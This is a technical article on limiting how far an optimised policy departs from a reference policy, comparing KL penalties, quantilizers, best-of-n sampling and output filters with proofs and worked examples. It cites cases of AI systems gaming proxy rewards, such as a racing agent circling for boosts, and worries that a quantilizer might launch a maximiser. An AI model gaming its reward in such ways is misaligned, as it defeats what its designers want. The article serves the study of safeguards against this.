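# Distributional and per-instance constraints on optimised policies relative to a reference policy

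## Reference policies and the levels at which they can constrain an optimised policy

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for each input. An output may be a robot's movement, a chatbot's answer or a whole document. A language model is a policy that assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question and samples its reply from them. Developers commonly train a policy to score highly on some measure of success. Because the measure is imperfect, training can produce behaviour that scores well but is useless or harmful. One family of safeguards limits how far the trained policy may depart from a reference policy, whose behaviour people already know and, to some degree, trust.

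Researchers call the imperfect score a proxy reward because it stands in for a true reward (what the designers want) that nobody can fully write down. Training on the proxy produces the optimised policy, written π. The reference policy, written ρ, is also called the base policy. It may be a model that imitates people, or the same language model before its last stage of training.

Proxy rewards fail in ways that are easy to recognise afterwards. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a system that learned to play the racing game Coastrunners. It maximised its score by travelling in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never completed the race. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives a hypothetical case with higher stakes, in which a system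 tasked with winning money on the stock market has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

### Why designers stay near a reference

The case for a reference policy rests on how designers choose proxy rewards. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy with some range of behaviour in mind. In a traffic simulator, for example, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because higher speeds accompany better traffic as long as people drive in the usual way. The paper's definition of a proxy therefore requires only that it correlate with the true reward on behaviour that the reference policy produces. The two rewards may differ by any amount on behaviour that the reference policy rarely or never produces.

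The same reasoning applies to proxies learned from data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs of a language model, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the proxy reward. The people saw outputs from one particular policy, so their judgements provide little information about outputs that this policy would almost never write. Laidlaw and colleagues studied RLHF and simulations of traffic control, pandemic mitigation and blood glucose regulation. In all four settings, the proxy and the true reward correlated under the reference policy. When they optimised the proxy without constraint, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below what the reference policy had achieved, which is how they define reward hacking.

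According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a tight constraint to a mediocre reference policy keeps the optimised policy mediocre, while a loose one lets it exploit errors in the proxy reward. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) assume only that the trusted policy avoids the particular bad outcomes at issue, not that it behaves well in every respect.

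### Comparing two policies

The simplest comparison uses the probability ratio for a single output, π(y|x)/ρ(y|x), which is how many times as likely output y is under the optimised policy π as under the reference policy ρ, given input x. If the reference produces an answer 2% of the time and the optimised policy produces it 6% of the time, the ratio is 3.

The KL divergence (named after Kullback and Leibler) condenses all the ratios for one input into one number. It is the average of the logarithm of the ratio, over the outputs of the optimised policy:

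KL(π‖ρ) = Σ_y π(y|x) · ln [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Suppose the reference answers "yes" and "no" equally often, and the optimised policy answers "yes" 90% of the time. The ratios of the optimised policy's probabilities to the reference's are 1.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", so the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the same divergence is 0.53 bits. The order of the policies matters, since swapping them gives 0.51 nats. Cohen and colleagues interpret the divergence as the evidence an observer can expect to gain, by watching the optimised policy, that the outputs come from it and not from the reference.

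RLHF usually penalises divergence from the reference policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective as the proxy reward minus β times KL(π‖ρ), averaged over prompts, where the developers choose β. The penalty discourages divergence but does not fix its final amount, whereas a KL budget caps the total.

The Wasserstein distance is another way to compare two policies. It is the smallest average distance that outputs must move to turn one policy's output distribution into the other's, given a chosen measure of how far apart two outputs are.

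Each of these comparisons requires choosing which distribution to compare. A conditional distribution gives probabilities when another variable, such as the input, is known. A marginal distribution averages over that variable. If half of a model's inputs are medical questions and half are coding questions, and it refuses 20% of the medical questions and none of the coding questions, its conditional refusal rates are 20% and 0%, and its marginal refusal rate is 10%.

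A joint distribution gives the probability of each combination of outputs. If two answers are each "yes" half the time and are independent, both are "yes" in 25% of cases. If the second always matches the first, both are "yes" in 50% of cases, and if the second is always the opposite of the first, they are never both "yes". Each answer has the same marginal distribution in all three situations, so the marginals alone do not determine how the answers depend on each other.

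A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each with a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. The joint probability of a whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities. If a first token has probability 50% and a second has probability 20% after it, the pair has probability 10%. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a paper on copyright risk, uses this factorisation. Cohen and colleagues note that the KL divergence of the whole sequence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A hundred tokens with 0.01 nats each total 1 nat, so a small limit per token may allow a large total divergence over a long document.

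### Four levels of constraint

Constraints relative to a reference can apply at four levels: to an average over inputs, to the output distribution for each input, to the probability of each output, or to the realised output, which is the one the policy actually produces. Papers do not always distinguish these levels, and the terms "distributional" and "per-instance" can add to the confusion. A distributional constraint limits the policy's probabilities as a whole, whereas a per-instance constraint must hold separately for every instance, which may be an input or an output. A KL limit for every input is therefore per-instance with respect to inputs and distributional with respect to outputs.

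A running example shows how much the level of the constraint matters. Let H be a harmful output that the reference policy produces with probability one in a million on every input. Suppose the proxy reward does not account for the harm and scores H above every other output, so the optimised policy makes H as likely as the constraint allows.

**An average over inputs.** *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) sets its safety target at this level. The user declares a tolerance for risk, such as a maximum rate of false claims in answers to medical questions, and the method keeps the expected loss, averaged over the inputs the system meets, within that tolerance. This suits an operator who cares about the overall failure rate. It offers less to a person with an unusual question, because a system that fails on 1% of inputs on average can still fail on every input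 of a kind that makes up 1% of the traffic.

An averaged KL limit has the same gap. Producing H with certainty on an input gives a KL divergence of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats, for that input. If the limit is 1 nat on average, the optimised policy can do this on roughly 7% of inputs, provided that it copies the reference on all the others.

**The output distribution for each input.** A limit at this level must hold on every input, so small divergences on some inputs cannot offset a large one on another. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) derived a method that called for a bound on the KL divergence at every state (their term for the situation in which the policy acts). They judged this impractical to solve, because it has as many constraints as there are states, and bounded the average over states instead. The averaged version performed about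 as well in their experiments, but these measured learning performance on simulated locomotion and Atari games, and the reference was the previous version of the policy rather than a trusted one. (Their KL divergence also runs in the opposite direction, from the old policy to the new.) The result gives little reason to expect averaging to be harmless when the concern is a rare input.

Work on copyright uses the stricter form. *Anchored Decoding* defines a guarantee that, for every prompt and every length of text, limits the divergence from a safe model trained only on permissively licensed text. In the running example, a budget of 1 nat per input lets the optimised policy produce H with a probability of about 9.5%.

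**The probability of each output.** A cap is an upper limit on the ratio of each output's probability under the optimised policy to its probability under the reference. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) defines two limits in the same framework, where the reference is a model trained without access to a given copyrighted work. One is on the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio. The other is on the "maximum KL divergence", which is the largest log ratio of any output, so this limit is a cap. A cap has the advantage of carrying over from single outputs to sets of outputs. If no output is more than k times as likely as under the reference, then neither is any event, such as "the output closely resembles this novel". This holds even if we don't know which outputs belong to the set.

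With a cap of e (about 2.718), the optimised policy can produce H with a probability of at most 2.7 in a million. The cap limits every log ratio to 1, since the natural logarithm of e is 1, while the budget of 1 nat limits only the average log ratio to 1. Under the budget, the ratio for H can reach about 95,000, as long as the ratios for other outputs bring the average down. A cap on the ratio also bounds the KL divergence, as Prinster and colleagues point out, but the converse is false.

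Several methods with different purposes cap probabilities relative to a reference. Taylor's q-quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the reference distribution, ranked by expected proxy reward. Carey gives the resulting cap as 1/q, so a 0.1-quantilizer makes no action more than ten times as likely as the reference does. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several models, some of which may be unsafe, into a sampler that either gives an output or abstains. For any fixed prompt and any set of unsafe outputs, the sampler's risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest models in the group, where the user chooses R.

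A filter or ban acts on the **realised output**. It blocks H whenever the policy draws it, so the probability that H gets through is zero, whatever the policy. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, proves that among all policies restricted to an allowed set of outputs, the closest to the reference in KL divergence is the reference conditioned on that set (i.e. resampled until the output is allowed). Its divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reference gives to the set. For a ban on H alone, this is about one millionth of a nat. By contrast, a KL limit of 1 nat still allows the policy to produce H with probability 9.5%.

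A filter has to recognise H, which can be difficult. Kalai and colleagues stress that some unsafe outputs, such as an image with a secret message hidden in it, are provably undetectable by inspection, and that weaknesses planted in long computer programs can be provably hard to find. Caps and budgets are appealing in large part because they need no description of the harm. A filter also does not constrain the policy among the outputs it lets through.

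| What the constraint limits | The limit in the running example | Highest probability of H on a single input |
|---|---|---|
| Average over inputs | KL of 1 nat, averaged | 100%, on up to about 7% of inputs |
| Output distribution for each input | KL of 1 nat on every input | about 9.5% |
| Probability of each output | ratio of at most e | about 2.7 in a million |
| Realised output | a filter that recognises H | 0 |

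The limits in the upper three rows all concern probabilities, and none of them forbids an output that the reference can produce. The reference itself satisfies every such limit, since its ratio to itself is 1 for each output and its divergence from itself is zero, yet it produces H once in a million draws. The limits do exclude any output that the reference could never produce, because any probability on it would make the ratio and the KL divergence infinite. Cohen and colleagues count this among the merits of KL regularisation. Vyas and colleagues state that their framework compares the probability distributions of models rather than "particular outputs themselves".

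One of the two remaining questions is whether matching the reference's distribution, even perfectly, limits any individual output. An optimised policy with exactly the reference's probabilities still produces H at the same rate, and the match does not obviously determine on which occasion, or for whom, H appears.

The other question is how designers who want to permit some kinds of dependence between outputs, and exclude the rest, can specify which. A cap of e on the marginal probability of H allows at most 2.7 occurrences, on average, in a million outputs. That average could come from occasional isolated failures, or from a 2.7-in-a-million chance that all million outputs are H. Existing guarantees tend either not to cover dependence between outputs or to assume there is none. Kalai and colleagues state their bounds per prompt and warn that leaked information can accumulate over repeated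 calls. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post that extends quantilizers to sequential decisions, assumes that costs are independent.

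## Proofs about quantilizers: a cap on the probability of every output

Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers in 2015, proved that sampling from the top-scoring part of the reference distribution earns the most proxy reward of any policy with the same cap on probability ratios. Her short proof also shows why designers who worry about unknown harms should want a cap. The topic page *Quantilization* on LessWrong, where Taylor posted the result, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. However, a close relative, best-of-n sampling, is commonly used with language models.

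Taylor's theorem concerns one decision on one input, so ρ(y) is short for ρ(y|x) below. U(y) is the expected proxy reward of output y. Researchers who write about quantilizers usually call outputs "actions".

### Definition and an example with ten actions

A q-quantilizer, where q is greater than 0 and at most 1, ranks the outputs from highest to lowest expected proxy reward. It goes down the list and gives each output 1/q times its reference probability until the probabilities add up to 1. The last output to receive any probability gets whatever is left, and all outputs below it get zero. With q = 1, the result is the reference policy. As q shrinks towards 0, the quantilizer approaches a maximiser that always picks the highest-scoring output the reference policy can produce.

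Here is the calculation for q = 0.2, which multiplies reference probabilities by 5:

| Action | Proxy reward | Reference probability | 0.2-quantilizer | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 4% | 20% | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 6% | 15% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 4% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 12% | 0 | 0 |
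| 10 | 2 | 8% | 0 | 0 |

The first three actions take 75% of the probability. Actions 4 and 5 are tied, and their full shares (30% and 20%) together exceed the remaining 25%. Carey orders tied actions arbitrarily, so if action 4 comes first, it gets the whole 25%. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) instead divides the remainder in proportion to the reference probabilities, as the table does. Both rules give the same expected proxy reward and respect the same cap, so the theorem holds under either.

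The reference earns an average proxy reward of 5.18 in this example, the quantilizer 8.05 and a maximiser 10.

### Why a limit on unknown costs amounts to a cap

Let c(y) be the cost function, i.e. the harm that output y does beyond what the proxy reward records. Designers know that c is never negative, but they do not know which outputs are costly. They therefore cannot promise a particular expected cost. They can, however, ask for a limit relative to the reference, and demand that it hold whatever the cost function turns out to be:

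Σ_y π(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_y ρ(y) c(y), for every c ≥ 0

This allows up to ten times the reference's expected cost when q = 0.1, and up to a hundred times when q = 0.01. MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper gives these two cases.

Taylor proved that a policy satisfies this condition exactly when π(y) ≤ ρ(y)/q for every output y, and that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward of all the policies that satisfy it.

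The cost limit implies the cap. Suppose that some output y* broke the cap, so that π(y*) > ρ(y*)/q. Consider the cost function that is 1 for y* and 0 for every other output. The expected cost is then π(y*) under π and ρ(y*) under the reference. The first is more than 1/q times the second, which contradicts the cost limit.

The cap, π(y) ≤ ρ(y)/q for every output y, implies the cost limit. Because c(y) is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(y) preserves the inequality, and summing over all outputs then gives the limit.

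**Filling from the top is optimal.** Write Q for the quantilizer, and M for the proxy reward of the last output to which it gives any probability. Let π be any other policy that respects the cap, and consider this product for each output:

[Q(y) − π(y)] · [U(y) − M]

If U(y) is above M, the quantilizer gives y as much probability as the cap allows, so neither factor is negative. If U(y) is below M, the quantilizer gives y zero probability, so neither factor is positive. If U(y) equals M, the second factor is zero. The product is therefore never negative, and neither is its sum over all outputs. In that sum, the terms with M cancel because both policies' probabilities sum to 1, leaving the quantilizer's expected proxy reward minus that of π. So π cannot do better than the quantilizer. In the ten-action example, no policy that keeps every ratio at or below 5 can average more than 8.05.

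The first step of the proof relies on the condition holding for every cost function c. Designers who cannot rule out that a single output has all the cost must cap the probability of every output. If they are willing to assume more about c, a weaker constraint could be enough. Such assumptions matter most when a policy makes many decisions whose costs interact.

### From the cap to a guarantee on performance

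A limit relative to the reference is worth little unless the reference's own cost is low. Carey makes this explicit by treating true performance as the sum of the proxy reward and a hidden reward, which designers left out of their specification. He assumes that under the reference the hidden reward averages no worse than −k. His reasoning is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will then demonstrate it. When the hidden reward consists only of costs, the cap gives

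expected true performance of the q-quantilizer ≥ (its expected proxy reward) − k/q

Suppose that action 1 in the table exploits a flaw in the proxy and has a cost of 50, while the other nine actions have no cost. The reference's expected cost is k = 0.5. After subtracting costs, the reference achieves 4.68, the 0.2-quantilizer 5.55 and the maximiser −40. The quantilizer cannot do worse than 5.55 under any cost function with k = 0.5, because its expected cost is at most 2.5.

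The best choice of q depends on k. For k = 0.5, the guarantee is highest at q = 0.4, where it is 5.90. Stricter selection is dangerous. In this example, a 0.01-quantilizer always picks action 1, because it multiplies that action's 1% reference probability by 100. If k were above about 0.72, the 0.2-quantilizer's guarantee would fall below that of imitating the reference. Designers therefore need an estimate of the reference's hidden cost, which they have not managed to write down. The theorem relates the two policies' costs but cannot provide that estimate.

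Carey's version of Taylor's optimality result also covers policies chosen without a cap. If such a policy's largest probability ratio is r, an adversary can raise its expected cost to r times k by placing all of the reference's expected cost, k, on the output with that ratio. The quantilizer with q = 1/r never has a higher expected cost than that, and it earns at least as much proxy reward as the policy. If the policy gives any probability to an output that the reference never produces, its expected cost has no limit, because a cost placed on that output does not add to k.

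The guarantee therefore requires randomness. A policy that always picks one output y has a ratio of 1/ρ(y) for it, which is one million if the reference produces y once in a million draws. Carey applies this to algorithms that pick the output with the highest weighted sum of proxy reward and resemblance to the demonstrations. Where outputs form a continuum, each has a reference probability of zero, and such an algorithm's losses are unbounded even though its score rewards imitation.

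In the running example, H has a reference probability of one in a million, so the cap at q = 0.01 is one in ten thousand. Because H scores highest, the 0.01-quantilizer produces it with exactly that probability, and a maximiser would produce it every time. If H has a cost of one million and all other outputs cost nothing, the expected cost of a decision is 1 under the reference, 100 under the quantilizer and one million under the maximiser.

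### Best-of-n sampling obeys the same kind of cap

A developer can run a quantilizer without writing down the reference's probabilities, by drawing outputs from the reference until one reaches a chosen threshold of proxy reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) call this procedure "rewind-and-repeat" in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If a draw reaches the threshold with probability w, the procedure is a quantilizer with q = w and takes 1/w draws on average.

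Best-of-n sampling, a more familiar procedure, draws n outputs from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. An output y can be selected only if at least one of the n draws is y, which has probability at most n times ρ(y). Best-of-n therefore has the same cap on probability ratios as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, and Taylor's cost limit applies to it unchanged.

Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability of each output under best-of-n when no two outputs have the same reward. Let F be the probability that a reference draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n then produces y with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, which is the chance that no draw scores higher than y minus the chance that every draw scores lower. The ratio of this probability to y's reference probability comes near the cap of n only for rare outputs at the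 very top of the ranking. H is such an output, and with n = 100 its probability is just under one in ten thousand, almost the same as under the 0.01-quantilizer. Lower down the ranking, the ratio falls smoothly, whereas a quantilizer's ratio drops to zero at the threshold. In the ten-action example, best-of-5 has an average proxy reward of about 7.5, compared with 8.05 for the 0.2-quantilizer under the same cap of 5.

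### What a cap implies about KL divergence

If every probability ratio is at most 1/q, every log ratio is at most ln(1/q). The KL divergence is an average of log ratios, so it cannot exceed ln(1/q). For q = 0.01, the limit is about 4.6 nats. A quantilizer reaches this limit if it includes each output at the threshold either fully or not at all, because every output it can produce then has a ratio of exactly 1/q.

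Best-of-n stays further below its limit. Beirami and colleagues prove that its divergence is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, which for n = 100 is about 3.6 nats. Their proof represents each reference draw by its rank, a random number spread evenly between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). Best-of-n returns the highest of n such numbers, which has probability density n·vⁿ⁻¹ at rank v. The divergence of that density from the even one is

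∫₀¹ n·vⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·vⁿ⁻¹) dv = ln n − (n−1)/n

Real outputs are discrete, so each covers an interval of ranks. Merging the ranks within an interval cannot increase the divergence, so the equation becomes an upper bound.

Several earlier papers had used the formula as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues show that it is not, using a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long texts, the formula is usually a good approximation, because each possible text is very improbable. If no output has a reference probability above one in a million, the error at n = 100 is at most 0.02 nats.

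The better method depends on which constraint designers care about. Beirami and colleagues measure success by the win rate, the probability that a policy's output scores higher than a fresh draw from the reference (a tie counts as half). With the same cap of 100, the 0.01-quantilizer has a win rate of 99.5% and best-of-100 at most 99.0%. If the two methods must instead have the same KL divergence of 3.6 nats, q must rise to about 0.027, which lowers the quantilizer's win rate to about 98.7%. Best-of-100 then has the higher win rate, provided that outputs are rare enough for that rate to be close to 99.0%.

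Best-of-n can coincide with the policy that earns the most proxy reward within a KL budget. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, show when this happens for a single output drawn from a continuous range. The reward must have a maximum, and the reference's chance of scoring below a given level must shrink exponentially as that level drops. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions about how the text and its reward arise, that the per-token difference between the two policies shrinks as texts get longer. That result needs n to grow exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens requires n to be about 22,000, so the cap on each output's probability still holds but is very loose.

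A KL limit does not imply a cap, as the running example showed for a budget of 1 nat. A policy limited only to 4.6 nats, the divergence that the 0.01-quantilizer uses, can produce H with a probability of about 38%, compared with 0.01% under the cap. No KL limit above zero is small enough to guarantee a cap. If the reference gives an output a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, a policy can raise it to one in a thousand at a divergence of less than 0.1 nats, which multiplies the probability by more than 10⁴⁰.

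### Objections to quantilizers

**Even a rare catastrophe may be too likely once its probability is multiplied by 1/q.** One in ten thousand may be a tolerable rate for a rude answer but not for a catastrophe. A quantilizer is also, by construction, up to 1/q times as dangerous as its reference. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizers add little to the safety of generative models, which produce outputs like those in their training data. A reply in the discussion accepts this but says that the purpose of quantilizers is to be safer than systems that do not generate from a reference at all, and only when the training distribution is in fact safe and the task does not require heavy filtering. The reply puts less weight on the factor 1/q than on the danger that the training distribution was never safe.

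If designers know the reference's probability of catastrophe, they can solve for q. For example, if that probability is one in a million, q must be at least 0.1 to keep H at or below one in 100,000. Designers usually do not know the probability, and ordinary testing will not detect one that low.

The cap limits benefits as well as costs, since the same inequality holds for any non-negative quantity. If people have a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a cure for a disease, a 0.01-quantilizer with a human reference has at most a one-in-ten-million chance. According to MIRI, Taylor suggests a partial solution called "targeted impact", in which designers require low impact only within a restricted domain.

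The cap also limits how often a quantilizer hands its decision to a maximiser. If the reference does so once in 100 million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in a million. Satisficers, which accept any action above some level of expected reward, might build a maximiser because launching a powerful one is an excellent way to reach that level. To the objection that a quantilizer might do the same, MIRI answers that launching a maximiser need not be a good way to quantilize. This answer fails if the reference consists of people who routinely launch optimisers.

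**Ordinary actions may have large costs and large benefits that cancel.** Everyday choices can have big consequences that nobody foresees, such as causing one accident and preventing another, yet their average effect may be close to zero. Taylor's theorem covers only the costs, so the reference policy's expected cost may be enormous even when its net effect is harmless. A quantilizer may keep the costs and lose the benefits that offset them. MIRI lists this among the situations in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

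Carey's analysis puts a number on the problem. Suppose the hidden reward of an action can be as high as b, and averages no worse than −k under the reference. The shortfall from b is then a non-negative cost, with a reference average of at most k + b, and the cap multiplies this average by at most 1/q. Rearranging gives

average hidden reward of the q-quantilizer ≥ −k/q − b·(1−q)/q

The second term accounts for hidden benefits that offset hidden harms in the reference average. Suppose 99% of reference behaviour has a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% has a hidden harm of 99, so that the average is zero. If the harmful 1% scores highest on the proxy, a 0.01-quantilizer loses 99 on every decision, even though k is zero. If the proxy's ranking is instead unrelated to the hidden effects, the quantilizer's average hidden reward is the same as the reference's. The worst case becomes a serious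 concern when there is reason to think that high scores and hidden harm coincide, which is also the situation that motivates quantilizers.

**A quantilizer resembles a maximiser that can output only a few bits.** In a long list of independent draws from the reference, fixed in advance, about one draw in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q, so naming one takes roughly log₂(1/q) bits, or 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. A maximiser limited to that many bits can therefore name a draw as good as the quantilizer's typical choice. Conversely, if the reference gives every n-bit strategy a probability of around 2⁻ⁿ, a quantilizer with q near 2⁻ⁿ does about as well as a maximiser limited to n bits. Critics infer that quantilization is only a way of restricting an AI's output channel, which safety researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

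The resemblance is real, since the 0.01-quantilizer's KL divergence is also 6.6 bits and best-of-100 is a maximiser choosing among 100 options. But the argument is only about how much proxy reward the two systems can earn, and it leaves out the costs. The cap, and with it the limit on every cost function, holds when a system uses its few bits to select among actual samples from the reference. There is no limit if the system can use them to specify a short command that the reference would never issue. The second half of the comparison also relies on a reference that favours short programs, which is quite unlike a model of human behaviour.

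In *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* on LessWrong, Alex Altair raised the idea of discarding the highest-scoring outputs, since they may be the most suspicious, and sampling from, say, the 80th to the 99th percentile. One answer posted there is that quantilizers maximise a lower bound on true performance by limiting how far the distribution shifts, and that cutting off the top does not improve this bound.

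In the ten-action example, removing action 1 and moving its 5% probability to actions 4 and 5, with the cap still at 5, lowers the average proxy reward from 8.05 to 7.90. The worst-case cost stays the same, because an adversary can place the cost on action 2 instead. If designers know that any hidden cost lies in action 1, removing that action is clearly right. With a cost of 50 there, the trimmed policy averages 7.90 net of the cost, and the untrimmed policy averages 5.55.

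So trimming requires the further assumption that the proxy's errors grow towards the top of the ranking. Designers who knew enough about how the errors are distributed could calculate the best percentile and always choose the output there, instead of sampling at random. But small mistakes in that knowledge can change the calculated percentile a lot. Quantilizers make sense for designers who do not trust their own estimates of where the errors are.

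### When imitation or maximisation has the better guarantee

The theorem assumes that the hidden reward is never positive, or at least has a known upper bound. Carey works out which policy has the best guaranteed performance under other assumptions. In each case, the hidden reward averages at least −k under the reference policy.

| What designers know about the hidden reward | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true performance |
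|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | a quantilizer | its proxy reward − k/q |
| Never above b | a quantilizer | its proxy reward − k/q − b(1−q)/q |
| Never below −m, no ceiling | maximiser or imitator, whichever is higher | highest proxy reward − m, or the reference's proxy reward − k |
| No floor and no ceiling | imitator | the reference's proxy reward − k |

When q = 1, the quantilizers in the first two rows imitate the reference policy. If the extra proxy reward is too small to outweigh the extra cost, the best quantilizer is the reference policy.

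Intermediate policies lose their advantage when hidden losses are capped at m but hidden benefits are unlimited. The 0.2-quantilizer in the example never takes actions 6 to 10. An adversary can place a large hidden benefit on those actions, which keeps the reference's average acceptable, and the maximum loss m on every action the quantilizer does take. The quantilizer is then left with 8.05 − m, while a maximiser would have had 10 − m. Carey proves that a similar construction works against any policy, so no policy has a better guarantee than both maximising and imitation. If m is 3 in the example and k is 0.5, maximising guarantees 7 and imitation guarantees 4.68. If m is 50, imitation is the better choice.

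If costs have neither a floor nor a ceiling, only a policy that exactly imitates the reference has any guarantee. Any other policy takes some action more often than the reference does and another less often. An adversary can assign a cost to the first action and a benefit to the second, sized so that they cancel out in expectation under the reference. Under the other policy they add up to a positive expected cost, which the adversary can make arbitrarily large by scaling both up.

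Designers therefore have to judge which row describes their task. One of Carey's test environments, a pinball game, belongs in the first row. Its score omits only a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, so the hidden reward cannot be positive. An autonomous agent whose actions have far-reaching consequences, good and bad, is closer to the last row, where even a mild quantilizer has no guarantee. Carey's trained quantilizers did not always do best where the theory favoured them.

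## Proofs about KL divergence: a limit on the average

Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling cap the probability of every output relative to the reference policy, whereas KL regularisation limits only the average log ratio of the two policies' probabilities. A KL-regularised policy can earn more proxy reward than a quantilizer with the same divergence, but it can also make a rare output many thousands of times as likely as the reference does. If the proxy reward has occasional extreme values, a policy can have arbitrarily high expected proxy reward at almost zero divergence and still be no more useful than the reference.

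The proofs again concern a single input. E_π[U] is the average of the proxy reward U over the outputs of π.

### The optimum of reward minus a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty aims to maximise E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖ρ). The policy that does this is the reference reweighted by an exponential function of the reward:

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y ρ(y) · exp(U(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting, so π* is the tilted policy. If one output's reward is β higher than another's, its probability ratio is e (about 2.7) times as large.

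*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a short proof. Taking logarithms in the definition of π* gives U(y) = β ln[π*(y)/ρ(y)] + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective, for any policy π, gives

E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖ρ) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so the tilted policy is the unique optimum.

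The tilted policy also has the highest expected reward of any policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is no larger than the tilted policy's. Any other such policy has a lower objective value and no larger a penalty, so its expected reward must be lower. Smaller values of β correspond to larger limits on the divergence.

In the ten-action example from the previous section, the tilted policy with β = 1 has an average proxy reward of 8.37 and a divergence of 1.40 nats. The 0.2-quantilizer has a lower average proxy reward (8.05) and a slightly higher divergence (1.44 nats). But the tilted policy chooses action 1 about 21% of the time, 21 times as often as the reference does, while the quantilizer can choose no action more than 5 times as often as the reference does. If action 1 has a hidden cost of 50, the average reward after subtracting this cost is −2.06 for the tilted policy,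 5.55 for the quantilizer and 4.68 for the reference.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a rule for updating beliefs. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result to get a posterior distribution. Here the reference is the prior, exp(U/β) takes the place of the likelihood, and the tilted policy is the posterior. By the identity above, training with the penalty amounts to searching for the policy closest to that posterior in KL divergence, a standard technique called variational inference.

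Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The penalty preserves some of the reference policy's variety. The reading also distinguishes the mistake of choosing the wrong target distribution from a failure to reach the target.

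The KL penalty does not make the proxy reward more trustworthy, because an error in the proxy affects the update in the same way as evidence. The reference's odds against H are a million to one. A reward lead of β · ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8β, over all other outputs makes those odds even. At β = 0.1, that lead is about 1.4.

### How much reward a given divergence can buy

The formula for the tilted policy also gives the largest possible gain in proxy reward. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that

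E_π*[U] − E_ρ[U] = β · [ KL(π*‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖π*) ]

The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. The result follows from averaging the log ratio ln[π*(y)/ρ(y)] = U(y)/β − ln Z over the tilted policy and over the reference. The first average is KL(π*‖ρ) and the second is −KL(ρ‖π*). Subtracting the second from the first cancels ln Z, so the sum of the two divergences equals the gain in reward divided by β. In the ten-action example with β = 1, the two divergences are 1.40 and 1.78 nats, and the gain is 3.19.

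Earlier work had described the gain as proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that researchers had observed this pattern in experiments, and that others had proved an upper bound of this form for rewards with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. They present their formula as disproving the square-root law, but the two agree when rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed. In that case, tilting raises the mean reward by σ²/β, where σ is the standard deviation, at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. With σ = 1, a divergence of 1 nat gives a gain of 1.41 and 10 nats give 4.47. Korbak and colleagues had listed the square-root pattern as unexplained by the Bayesian reading, and roughly normal rewards would account for it.

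A second version of the result is more practical, since it requires no samples from the tilted policy. For any quantity f, such as the true reward or a cost,

E_π[f] − E_ρ[f] = Cov_ρ( π/ρ, f )

Here Cov_ρ is the covariance under the reference, and the equation holds for every policy π that produces only outputs the reference can produce. It follows from writing π as ρ times the probability ratio, which averages 1 under the reference. For the tilted policy, the ratio depends only on the reward and Z, so developers can use the reference's outputs to estimate the best attainable gain before training.

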